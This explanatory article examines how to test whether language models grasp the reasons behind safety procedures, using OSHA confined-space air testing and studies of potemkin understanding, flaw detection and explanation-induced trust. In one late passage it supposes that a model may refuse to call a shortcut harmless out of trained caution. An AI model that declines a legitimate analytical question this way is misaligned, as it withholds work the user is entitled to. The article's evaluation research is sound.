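# How to test whether a language model understands the reasoning behind a safety procedure

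## What does it mean to understand a procedure and not just describe it?

A safety procedure is a fixed series of steps that people follow to avoid hurting anyone during a dangerous job. Hospitals, airlines, laboratories and chemical plants depend on them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can describe many of these procedures in the vocabulary of the people who wrote them. Workers and engineers now also use these models to adapt procedures and check them for gaps. Both tasks require an understanding of what each step is for, which a description does not demonstrate. Without that understanding, an adapted procedure may leave out a step that the others depend on.

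Understanding a procedure means knowing what each step achieves, what it depends on, and what happens if someone skips it or does it wrong. This knowledge is called *operational reasoning*, and a fluent description without it is called *plausible narration*. The words can be exactly the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a test.

### Testing the air in a confined space

In US workplace law, a confined space is one that is large enough for a worker to enter, has limited ways in and out, and is not designed for continuous occupancy, such as a tank, silo or pit. The air inside may have too little oxygen or contain flammable or toxic gas. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, requires testers to check oxygen first, then combustible gases and vapours, then toxic ones, under its rule on permit-required confined spaces,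 29 CFR 1910.146 (OSHA, 2018). Oxygen must be between 19.5 and 23.5 percent. Flammable gas counts as a hazard above a tenth of its lower flammable limit, the lowest concentration at which it will burn.

The rule gives the testing order twice without explaining it. The reasons are in an appendix, OSHA's *Procedures for Atmospheric Testing*. The oxygen test comes first because most combustible-gas meters depend on oxygen and give unreliable readings when there is too little of it. Flammable gases come before toxic ones because fire or explosion is usually the more immediate and more deadly threat.

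Oxygen matters because of how the meters work. The common type contains a catalyst such as platinum or palladium, according to OSHA's *Technical Equipment* (2014), a chapter of the agency's technical manual. Gas oxidises on the catalyst, which amounts to burning without a flame, and the meter converts the effect into a percentage of the lower explosive limit (another name for the lower flammable limit). Without oxygen the gas can't oxidise, so the reading drops towards zero however much gas is present. Most manufacturers specify at least 10 percent oxygen for an accurate reading, according to ISHN's *Detecting gas in confined spaces*, an article in a trade magazine for safety managers. A reading near zero can therefore mean either little gas or little oxygen, and the tester needs the oxygen figure to know which.

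OSHA issued *Use of Combination Oxygen and Combustible Gas Detectors* (1990), a bulletin to its regional offices, after an employee of a small welding firm died when the 4,000-gallon tank he or she was cutting up exploded. The tank had held leaded gasoline. Before the job, someone had steam-cleaned it repeatedly and purged it with nitrogen, and the last gas reading was below the explosive limit. OSHA blamed improper use of the meter and the operator's "incomplete understanding of its limitations", which include possible false readings when oxygen is at about 10 percent or below. The bulletin also warns that organic lead, which is found in leaded gasoline, poisons the sensor and lowers its readings. OSHA did not link lead to this explosion, but the tank's history was a second reason to distrust the reading.

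Taking the same three readings in the wrong order can hide a danger. Suppose a tester checks a nitrogen-purged tank for flammable gas first and gets a low number, then finds that oxygen is low as well. The natural response to low oxygen is to blow in air, but the remaining fuel vapour needs air to burn. OSHA warns of a similar case, in which a space too rich in gas to burn may give a false reading of "noncombustible", and a sudden inflow of air can quickly make it explosive. A tester who knew why oxygen comes first would discard the early gas reading and take it again, and the fixed order protects testers who do not know.

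Two hypothetical answers to the question of how to test a tank before entry illustrate the difference. Both give the correct order of tests. The first also recommends a calibrated instrument and says the order is critical because it identifies the most serious hazards first and keeps entrants safe. The second explains that the flammable-gas sensor needs oxygen, so in a tank full of nitrogen, reversing the order could yield a reading near zero with fuel vapour still inside. A grader who had only the text of the rule would give both full marks. But only the second answer explains what the reversed order would hide. The first mentions only "the most serious hazards", a phrase that would fit any step of any procedure.

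### Four abilities

Operational reasoning consists of four abilities: saying what a step is for, predicting the result of a change, naming what the step relies on, and recognising when the reason for the step no longer applies. A person or a model can have some of these abilities without the others.

Explaining what a step is for is harder than it looks, because a step can have more than one purpose. A tester measures oxygen in a tank to find out whether a person can breathe there and whether the next reading will be valid. Only the second purpose explains why oxygen is tested first. The answer "because people need to breathe" gives a true reason for the test but doesn't explain the order.

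A prediction has to change with the facts. In a tank of ordinary air, at about 20.9 percent oxygen, reversing the first two tests hides nothing, so a good answer is that it does no harm on this occasion. In a tank full of nitrogen, the gas reading is worthless. At 15 percent oxygen, the level is well below the legal minimum for entry but above the 10 percent that most manufacturers want for the sensor, so the gas reading may well be sound. The appendix's warning, however, concerns an "oxygen deficient atmosphere", which the rule defines as anything under 19.5 percent, so somebody who had memorised the warning would dismiss the reading at 15 percent. That errs on the safe side, and a cautious tester might do the same until they had checked the instrument's manual, but the answer comes from remembering the warning rather than understanding how the sensor works.

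A procedure often depends on something it does not mention, which is called an *unstated condition*. The rule requires a calibrated instrument, but the reading depends on much else that the rule leaves out. The tester has to wait at least as long as the instrument takes to respond. Where gases lie in layers, OSHA advises testing about four feet ahead in the direction of travel and to each side. Silicone vapours make the combustible-gas sensor less sensitive, and OSHA cautions that the sensor may barely detect diesel or jet fuel vapour. Passing one test also does not mean the air would pass another. ISHN estimates that a worker who waited for the combustible-gas alarm could be breathing diesel vapour at 40 times the recommended limit.

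In August 1993 Kenneth Krukonis, technical manager at a paper mill in Massachusetts, wrote to OSHA about a safety rule after recognising that one of the reasons behind it did not apply at his mill. The rule required testing for oxygen first, then flammable gases, then toxic gases. He asked about a meter that sampled oxygen, then hydrogen sulfide (a toxic gas), then flammable gases, in an order that the operator could not change. Krukonis argued that the meter still tested oxygen first, as it had to, and that flammable gases did not need to come before toxic ones because the mill's confined spaces contained no flammable gas. He added that whoever wrote the rule had perhaps assumed separate instruments.

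OSHA (1994) accepted the mill's sequence, but for somewhat different reasons. The agency pointed out that hydrogen sulfide is itself flammable at concentrations from 4.3 to 46 percent, which weakened the claim about flammable gas. The fixed order was unnecessary because the meter ran through its cycle every five seconds, leaving almost no time for one hazard to go unnoticed while the tester dealt with another. OSHA added that the mill should average several cycles. Krukonis had reached an acceptable conclusion with one bad premise, and a grader who looked only at the conclusion would have missed the bad premise.

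ISHN's *Catalytic bead sensors* notes that infrared sensors work in inert atmospheres, so with one of these the gas reading no longer has to come after the oxygen reading. The oxygen test is still necessary because the entrant has to breathe. Someone with operational reasoning can drop this reason for the order while keeping the oxygen test.

All four abilities concern what a model can do, and the question is whether it can do it reliably across procedures, wordings and repeated tries. Tests of these abilities don't measure consciousness, since a model could pass them all without any inner experience, or have some and still fail. A plant manager deciding whether to trust a model's advice on tank entry needs to know only whether it passes.

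### Where the idea comes from

The closest match in philosophy is the work of James Woodward, who holds that a causal explanation has to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, C causes E if some possible intervention on C, one that affects E only through C, would change E or its probability. On this account, an explanation of E combines a true generalisation of this kind with the actual value of C, and has to show how E would have differed had C been different. This requirement excludes irrelevant details. The charge on a wire helps to explain the electric field around it because changing the charge changes the field, whereas changing the wire's colour does not. By the same standard, an explanation of the gas reading should include the oxygen level but not the paint on the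 tank.

Woodward's account also covers cases where a reason stops applying. A generalisation holds over some range of changes and fails outside it. Hooke's law, F = −kX, gives the restoring force F of a spring stretched by a distance X, but only until the spring stretches so far that it breaks. The link between gas concentration and meter reading also holds only within limits, which depend on the oxygen level and the state of the sensor, and the nitrogen-purged tank was outside those limits.

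According to the encyclopedia, critics object that this standard always favors the most detailed explanation, because it answers the most questions. The objection matters less for procedures than for science in general. A tester needs to know that the sensor fails without oxygen, because that changes what the tester does, but doesn't need to know the surface chemistry of palladium.

In *Models in Scientific Understanding* (2018), the Harvard philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that to understand a topic is to endorse a connected network of commitments that is grounded in fact, responds to evidence and "enables non-trivial inference, argument, and perhaps action". The inference must be non-trivial, so being able to repeat a rule is not enough. Elgin also allows understanding to rest on "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are not strictly true but help people to see a pattern. "Gas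 meters need oxygen" is arguably one of these. It is false of infrared meters and doesn't specify how much oxygen is needed, but it works for most tanks, and someone who understands it knows roughly when it doesn't.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) turns Elgin's account into a scheme for assessing the officials and executives who decide whether to deploy an AI system. They base these decisions on safety documents, some of them AI-generated, that may look coherent without any human understanding behind them. Assessors would look for evidence of grasp in five capabilities: reasoning, explaining, predicting, challenging and revising. These largely overlap with the four abilities, but challenging is a useful addition because a procedure can itself be wrong. Barrett and colleagues have devised tests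 for each capability but have not yet tried them out.

*Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1945) raises a problem for any test that consists of questions. Ryle imagined a clever chess player who teaches a poor one every rule and tactical maxim there is. The poor player can recite them all on demand but may still play badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position on the board. Ryle's other example is a pupil who understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, then so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this and recites it but still does not see the connection. Ryle writes that the pupil "considers reasons, but he fails to reason." More maxims or statements would not help in either case, because each new one must also be applied.

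The same holds for the air test. A model can recite "because the meter needs oxygen" as readily as it recites the order. Researchers recently named a related failure in language models "potemkin understanding." But Ryle's argument still leaves room for written tests. He counted reasoning as something a person does, well or badly, and held that someone shows a grasp of a rule of inference by making valid inferences and catching bad ones. Working out on paper what the meter would show in an unfamiliar tank is also something a person can do well or badly. No written test can assess manual skill, such as lowering a probe slowly enough for the sensor to keep up.

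Some people can talk like practitioners but cannot do the work. The sociologist Harry Collins became one of them by studying physicists who were searching for gravitational waves. According to a review in American Scientist, he learned to discuss the subject in a way that passes for expertise, but he could not perform the experiments or work through the mathematics. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004) placed this ability between book knowledge and bodily skill. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* describes its counterpart, contributory expertise, as the know-how that graduate students absorb during their apprenticeship. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) studied the idea with imitation games, in which a judge questions a practitioner and an imitator and tries to tell which is which. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins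 and Evans, 2015) later revisited the idea's origins and restated its essence.

A language model that can talk about physical work but not do it does not necessarily have interactional expertise, which is a real competence. A person who had it for confined-space work ought to be able to explain what reversing the order of the steps would hide, and that takes more than a plausible description of the procedure. Models also learn differently from Collins, who picked up the language in the company of physicists who could correct a mistake on the spot. A model gets most of its language from text.

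### What a language model learns from written procedures

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, often many billions. Training begins with software feeding the model passages from an enormous collection of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next. The penalty is therefore large when the model gave that token a very low probability. The software adjusts the values slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations, ratings of its answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check. The main phase, prediction, scores the model in the same way on a step and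 on the reason for it. Learning the reason sometimes improves prediction. For example, a model that has learned that the sensor needs oxygen can more easily predict how an account of a nitrogen-purged tank continues. But when a sentence recurs almost word for word in thousands of manuals, memorizing it lowers the penalty just as well.

Procedures also tend to supply more steps than reasons. The confined-space rule fits this pattern, though it is only one example. The entry permit must carry fifteen kinds of information, including the hazards, the test results and the names or initials of the testers, but none of them explains the order of the tests. OSHA does require training that gives workers the "understanding, knowledge, and skills" for the job. The employer certifies the training with names, signatures and dates, but the rule prescribes no way to check workers' understanding. Writing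 procedures this way is sensible because a worker at the mouth of a tank needs the next action, an inspector needs items to tick off, and the writer can assume that a trainer has covered the rest. The reasons appear elsewhere: the oxygen dependence in a non-mandatory appendix, the 10 percent figure in an accident bulletin, and the infrared exception in a trade magazine. A model's training data may well include all of these, but the model may still fail to combine them when a question about a particular tank requires it.

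## Why is a correct explanation weak evidence of understanding?

People who can explain an idea correctly can usually apply it too. A trainee who can explain that a gas meter needs oxygen, for example, can probably work out what it will show in a tank full of nitrogen. A correct explanation is weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a language model, which may explain an idea correctly and then misapply it in a way that few people would. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) sets out formally when a correct explanation is evidence of understanding and measures how often that inference fails. The paper names the failure after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

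### Why a few exam questions are enough for people

Although no exam can cover every use of a concept, a short one can test people's understanding because they get things wrong in a small number of regular ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake when defining a haiku, writing one or picking one out of a list, so one well-chosen question exposes it.

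Mancoridis and colleagues express this with functions. Let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* is a function f: X → {0, 1}, which gives a string 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it doesn't. Exactly one interpretation, f∗, is correct. Let H be the set of interpretations that people can hold, which includes f∗ and all the human misunderstandings. A *keystone* is a minimal set of strings S such that any interpretation in H that agrees with f∗ on all of S must be f∗ itself. In other words, it is a set of questions that a person would answer all correctly only if they understood the concept.

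Suppose people hold only three views of the haiku: the correct one, the view that its lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, and the view that any three-line poem counts. A single 5-8-5 poem is then a keystone, because only the correct view rejects it. But a model could reject that poem and also reject every genuine haiku about winter. It would pass the exam with the wrong interpretation, because no person misunderstands haikus in that way and so no examiner would think to include a winter haiku.

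If a model answers every question in a keystone S correctly, its interpretation f agrees with f∗ on S. If f also belongs to H, then f = f∗ by the definition of a keystone, so the model has understood the concept. The definition implies nothing about f if it lies outside H. An exam designed for people is therefore a valid test of models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people do. Some unfamiliar misunderstandings also produce a wrong answer to a keystone question, so the exam can still detect them. The exam fails when a misunderstanding produces right answers on all of S and wrong ones elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, and they call each string that the model gets wrong a *potemkin*.

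An exam score still has some predictive value, since a model that gets 95 percent on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95 percent on another sample from the same source. But a plant manager needs sound advice on applying the confined-space rule to a particular tank, and the exam score is evidence that the advice will be sound only if the model has no potemkins there.

### From defining a concept to using it

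To measure how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the keystone and then had models use the concept they had defined. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama-3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, all of which now have successors. The 32 concepts were 12 literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), 9 ideas from game theory (such as Pareto optimality) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). Each of the seven models defined every concept. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2 percent, or about 211, to be correct.

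The models did three tasks. For classification, the model decided whether an item was a true example of the concept. The items included poems from competitions held after the models' training data ended, games written by economics PhD students, and Reddit posts that psychologists had labelled for bias. For generation, the model produced its own example under constraints, such as a piece about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity". For editing, the model changed an example to make it fit or not fit the concept, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

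The *potemkin rate* is how often a model misapplies a concept that it has defined correctly. The researchers doubled this rate for the classification task, but not for the other two, because guessing gets half of all yes/no questions right. The doubled rate, 2 × (1 − accuracy), is 0 for perfect performance and 1 for guessing, so a classification rate of 0.55 means that 27.5 percent of answers were wrong.

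| Task | Potemkin rate | Answers wrong | Lowest and highest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | 27.5% | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1), 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% | 0.23 (Claude 3.5), 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% | 0.29 (Claude 3.5), 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

Classifying has the highest rate in the table, but the models actually made fewer mistakes on it than on the other tasks.

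In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when the researchers asked whether it rhymed, correctly answered that it didn't. A person who could explain the scheme and spot the error would be very unlikely to choose that word.

A correct definition is strong evidence of understanding only if those who don't understand the concept rarely produce one. As an invented example, suppose there is an even chance that a person understands a concept, and 99 percent of people who understand it can define it. If only 10 percent of people who don't understand it can define it, a correct definition raises the chance of understanding to about 91 percent. If 90 percent of them can, it raises the chance to only about 52 percent. Models are much closer to the second case, because they define almost everything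 correctly, including concepts that they go on to misapply.

### Models that disagree with themselves

A model could fail these tasks because it has a mistaken but consistent idea of the concept, like the person who counts 5-8-5, or because it has no settled idea at all. Mancoridis and colleagues tried to separate the two by having each model write examples and non-examples of a concept and then classify them in a fresh conversation. If the model's idea were consistent, its classifications would match what it had been asked to write. The researchers doubled the rate of mismatches, as they had the classifying rate, and called the result *incoherence*. It averaged 0.22 across nine models, a mismatch rate of 11 percent. GPT-4o scored 0.64 (32 percent), and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 0.03 (1.5 percent). The potemkin framework assumes that each model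 has one fixed interpretation of a concept, which looks doubtful for GPT-4o.

Another procedure needs no human labels beyond an existing answer key. The researchers took questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. When a model answered one correctly, they had it write and answer five related questions, and make a copy of each answer with a subtle error added. The same model then graded both versions without being told where they came from, and each unexpected grade counted against it. On average, about 31 percent of the grades were unexpected, which the researchers doubled to get a rate of 0.62.

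Mancoridis and colleagues describe this figure as a lower bound on potemkins. A model that rejects its own answer has made a mistake, either in the answer or in the rejection. If it approves its own wrong answer, the procedure doesn't count the mistake, so the true rate can only be higher. This argument works well for the original answers but is weaker for the deliberately spoiled ones, because a model that understands the concept can still miss a planted error through poor proofreading. That may be why o3-mini scored 0.66 here, worse than GPT-4o's 0.46, despite doing so well on incoherence.

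### How well do the results hold up?

People also memorise definitions without understanding them. Students often pass exams this way, and Ryle's pupil could recite a principle of inference without seeing what followed from it. If so, a definition alone is not a keystone even for people, and the experiment doesn't show that models misunderstand in a distinctively non-human way. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this objection. In a simulation, they added several correct classifications to the keystone, then counted a concept as understood if the model got ten more right. The larger keystone helped only modestly, but ten out of ten is a strict standard. A model that was right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, would meet it on only 35 percent of attempts.

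The lack of a matched human group is more serious. The researchers argue from selected examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the same mistakes, and the rhyming case is persuasive. How people would do on the whole set is less clear. Three psychologists labeled the Reddit posts by majority view, so a model could be marked wrong for agreeing with the one who dissented. On these posts DeepSeek-R1 had a potemkin rate of 0.82, or 59 percent accuracy, whereas on game theory it had 0.18, or 91 percent. The generating task in game theory had requirements such as making every number in a table of payoffs different, and a model could understand the concept and still fail to meet one of them. Gemini 2.0 failed on every game it generated, but it generated at most nine.

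The doubling makes the classifying results look worse than they are, but the researchers state it openly and it doesn't affect the other two columns. Even after allowing for these problems, a model that defines a concept correctly and then gets more than a quarter of yes/no questions about it wrong is a poor guide to a procedure, whether or not some students have the same weakness. The 2025 figures can't establish how current models would do. The best evidence on that comes from studies of related gaps.

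### Right answers with bad reasons

People who use a model to check a procedure rely on it to judge reasons as well as supply them. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) compared these abilities in nine models, from o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, and in 195 people. The researchers took correct solutions to school and competition maths problems and damaged the reasoning while keeping the final answer. They shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, removed a necessary fact, or replaced the argument with a circular one. Models and people graded the results from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

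Every model solved at least 94.7 percent of the original problems. The models also graded solutions well when the reasoning and the answer were both right or both wrong. But when bad reasoning led to a right answer, o1 detected the flaw only 25.2 percent of the time, GPT 5 51.6 percent, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the models, 83.4 percent. People solved 80.8 percent of their problems and detected 74.5 percent of the flaws, a drop of about 6 points. Fable 5 detected a larger share of flaws than people did, but its detection rate was still at least 11 points below its solving rate. Sun and colleagues call this difference between solving and detecting flaws the *production-evaluation gap*.

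The human comparison is useful but inexact, because people had only the easier problems and models did worse on the harder ones. People also scored close to chance when a step was missing, which is the flaw that matters most when checking a procedure for gaps.

In one example, a student has to say how many of 60 toy vehicles are trucks if there are twice as many cars as trucks. The student's solution invokes a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", as a badly written safety manual might, and asserts without any calculation that the answer is 20. GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks, dismissing the jargon as harmless and crediting the student with an equation the student never wrote.

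Sun and colleagues think that models often solve the problem themselves, see that the answer matches, and then excuse flaws in the reasoning. The models' written reasoning fits this account but doesn't always show how they reached their verdicts, so the researchers also tested the account directly. With four open-weight models (whose internal values anyone can download), they took flawed solutions that a model had approved and added one to the final answer. Depending on the model, 50.5 to 87.3 percent of the verdicts flipped, although the reasoning hadn't changed. Altering only the model's internal representation of the answer had a similar effect, so the correct answer had been helping to hide the flawed reasoning.

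In the air test, the equivalent would be a model that already has the correct order, with oxygen first, and so approves almost any reason for it. This is an extrapolation, since the study covers only mathematics, but it is plausible, and the right answer is usually written in a safety procedure.

### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they will do

Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the ability to work out what other people believe and want. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could use such beliefs once they had identified them. In a typical two-sentence story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable. The test has 1,147 stories, and each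 question has two answer choices, so guessing would score 50 percent.

GPT-4o scored 95.6 percent on what the character knew, 49.5 percent on what the character would do, and 15.3 percent on whether the character's behaviour was reasonable. A later version of the study added GPT-5, which scored 98.5, 64.4 and 40.0 percent. Scores far below 50 can't come from guessing. The models seem to have judged Mary by what they had read in the story, not by what she could have known. Some of the errors may come from the word "reasonable", which could mean sensible for Mary or sensible given the mould. But the wording can't explain the errors in predicting behaviour, and Gu and colleagues found that people were more consistent across the three questions.

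This matters for safety because procedures exist partly to protect people who lack information. A model might state correctly that a worker hasn't heard about the nitrogen in a tank, but still predict that the worker will stay outside.

When Gu and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer about the character's knowledge back into the prompt, its score rose from 67.0 to 96.9 percent on behaviour and from 24.9 to 84.1 percent on judgement. Asking it to think step by step raised the scores only to 77.2 and 39.4 percent. So the model could often make the connection once someone pointed it out. That is somewhat useful to an expert who knows what to point out, but much less useful to a worker who relies on the model to notice the connection.

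Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, looked at whether such failures come from a missing ability or from one the model has but doesn't use. Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified what characters knew 99.4 percent of the time but correctly predicted their behaviour only 28.9 percent of the time. A reminder raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2 percent. A worked example raised that accuracy to 66.0 percent, but the model's score on judging behaviour fell from 26.2 to 14.0. Some of the missing performance was evidently recoverable, although the researchers leave open whether a real limitation accounts for the rest.

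The results from Saxena and colleagues also depend heavily on the set-up. Gu and colleagues had earlier tested the same Llama model on the same collection of stories, and it scored 38.5 percent for behaviour and 54.6 percent for judgement. That judgement score is more than double the one Saxena and colleagues later measured. On two other sets of theory-of-mind questions, Saxena and colleagues found much smaller gaps, and in one case a model did better at applying than at identifying. They tested only three fairly small models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, so the size of the gap in today's largest models is still unknown.

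### Which gaps shrink in stronger models?

The table compares pairs of models from the same developer, with all scores converted to percentages so that higher is better.

| Ability | Earlier or simpler model | Later or reasoning model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples of a concept it can define | DeepSeek-V3: 71.5% | DeepSeek-R1: 76.5% | Mancoridis and colleagues |
| Editing such examples | DeepSeek-V3: 64% | DeepSeek-R1: 48% | Mancoridis and colleagues |
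| Agreeing with its own examples | GPT-4o: 68% | o3-mini: 98.5% | Mancoridis and colleagues |
| Grading its own sound and spoiled answers | GPT-4o: 77% | o3-mini: 67% | Mancoridis and colleagues |
| Noticing bad reasons for a right answer | o1: 25.2% | GPT 5: 51.6% | Sun and colleagues |
| Predicting behaviour from beliefs | GPT-4o: 49.5% | GPT-5: 64.4% | Gu and colleagues |
| Judging behaviour from beliefs | GPT-4o: 15.3% | GPT-5: 40.0% | Gu and colleagues |

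Self-contradiction has nearly vanished in the best reasoning models. Models have quickly become better at noticing bad reasons, and Fable 5's score of 83.4 percent suggests that this improvement has continued. Sun and colleagues speculate that some developers have already found ways to train this ability. Models have improved less evenly at applying their beliefs. The 2024 model o1-preview scored 84.1 percent on behaviour and 59.5 percent on judgement, well ahead of the later GPT-5. The evidence on whether models can use concepts they have defined is the least encouraging, but it is also the oldest, and two DeepSeek models are a weak basis for inferring a trend.

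Current models may not have the potemkin rates measured in 2025, but a newer model that gives better explanations may still have gaps in its understanding. Progress on one kind of task has not reliably carried over to others, so a test has to measure the ability that the user will rely on. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks Are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer et al., 2025) argues that a model can do well on questions about other minds but adapt badly to a partner, or the reverse.

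### Why readers find explanations convincing

This would matter less if people could tell a good explanation from a hollow one by reading it carefully. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read questions along with a model's explanations of its answers, then estimate the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all since replaced by newer models. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, so they reasonably represent people using a model outside their own field.

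The researchers used a statistic called AUC to measure how well people separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. People's ratings scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78, so those probabilities contained information about the models' reliability that their explanations didn't convey.

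In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave no reasons, just the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were more confident in the answers after short explanations than after none, and more confident still after long ones. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for no reasons.

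Length doesn't always have this effect. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations, found that neither the length of the answers nor their readability predicted how far people's confidence shifted. But length varied there because the answers were tailored to each person. Steyvers and colleagues set length deliberately, so their result is better evidence of what length does. Readability is the closest measure of fluency in either study, so the evidence for an effect is stronger for length than for fluency.

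Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. High-school graduates, in groups of 25, judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most of them, and half of the answers they saw were wrong. With no explanation, people accepted 60.4 percent of the right answers and 54.2 percent of the wrong ones. With an explanation that argued for the answer, these figures rose to 74.0 and 58.0 percent. With the model's full written reasoning, they were 75.0 and 54.0 percent.

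Palod and colleagues conclude that both kinds of explanation are persuasive but not informative. Their figures support a somewhat milder conclusion, because most of the added trust went to right answers, and the rise of about four points for wrong ones is too small to mean much with groups of this size. Still, people who had read an argument for a wrong answer accepted it more often than not. Their feeling of having understood was also a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When people found the model's written reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7 percent of the time but judged it correctly only 55.8 percent of the time, compared with 66.7 percent when they found the reasoning unhelpful. Specialist documents carry the same risk, since a hazard worksheet written by a model can resemble an expert's and still be mostly invalid.

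Explanations can also be made more useful. Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged answers better when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, with "I am not sure" attached to the doubtful ones. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but that sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. Palod and colleagues had one group read arguments for and against each answer. This group accepted 67.7 percent of the right answers and 46.9 percent of the wrong ones, and was the only group that did clearly better than people who saw no explanation at both accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. The result is tentative because the study had 25 people, but a user can easily ask a model for the case against its own advice.

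## What do questions about failure reveal?

A reader who can't tell from a well-written explanation whether a model understands a procedure can ask it a *failure question*: what would happen if someone got one step wrong, and why? Manuals mostly describe how a job goes when people follow the instructions, so a model can rarely answer such a question by repeating a manual's wording.

### Writing a failure question

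The writer makes one change to one step, such as having someone skip it, do it late, swap it with another, do only part of it or use the wrong instrument. If there were two changes, a model could get credit by explaining only the one it recognised. The table applies each kind of change to the air test for confined spaces.

| Change | What happens | What it could hide | When it would do no harm, despite a hazard |
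|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped | Nobody tests for toxic gas | A poisonous gas | The flammable-gas reading has already led the supervisor to cancel the entry |
| Late | The crew enters two hours after the test | Vapour that has since seeped out of sludge | Someone has kept a meter running in the tank throughout |
| Reversed | The tester checks flammable gas before oxygen | Fuel vapour in a tank with little oxygen | The fuel vapour is in ordinary air, where the sensor works |
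| Partial | The tester samples only at the hatch | A heavy gas lying at the bottom | A fan has mixed the air, so the gas shows up at the hatch too |
| Wrong instrument | The tester uses an infrared meter instead of a catalytic one | Hydrogen, which infrared sensors can't detect | The gas is methane, which they detect well |

A full failure question asks for the consequence of the change, the mechanism behind it, the first visible sign of trouble, and a case where the same change would do no harm.

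A tank has hydrogen sulfide at the bottom. A tester lowers 20 feet of clean hose through the hatch and switches on a pump, which draws air through the hose at two seconds per foot. The meter's sensors then need 30 seconds to settle. The tester writes down the readings 50 seconds after starting the pump, then stops it. What could go wrong, and how? What might the tester notice first? When would reading the meter at 50 seconds do no harm, even though the gas is there?

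Air from the bottom takes 40 seconds to reach the sensors, so they have had only 10 of the 30 seconds they need to respond. The tester records a hydrogen sulfide reading that is too low because it is still rising from zero. A worker may then climb down into air that could kill them. The first sign of the error is that the reading is still changing as the tester writes it down, and there may be no other sign once the pump stops.

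An early reading makes the tank look safer than it is, because the hose began full of clean air. If the reading at 50 seconds is already above the limit for entry, taking it early is harmless. Waiting would only push it higher, so the tester can call off the job at once. Someone who knows only that testers must wait for the meter would probably not think of this.

Without the condition that the gas is present, a model could reply that an early reading does no harm if the air is safe. That reply is true but requires no knowledge of hoses or sensors.

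The harmless case is also the hardest part to answer from memory. Investigators write accident reports because somebody got hurt, and manual writers have good reason to present every step as essential. Hardly anyone records the times a tester read the meter too early and nothing happened. A model can therefore learn the consequence, and often the mechanism, from accident reports. To find a harmless case, it has to work out which link in the chain of causes would be missing.

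A model might also understand the mechanism but refuse to call a shortcut harmless, because developers train models to be careful about safety. Describing the mistake as something that has already happened should help, because then nobody seems to be asking for permission. Graders should also mark the four parts separately, because a model may know that early readings get people killed without knowing why. Sometimes the correct answer is that there is no first sign, as with the catalytic meter in the nitrogen-purged tank.

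### Where the method comes from

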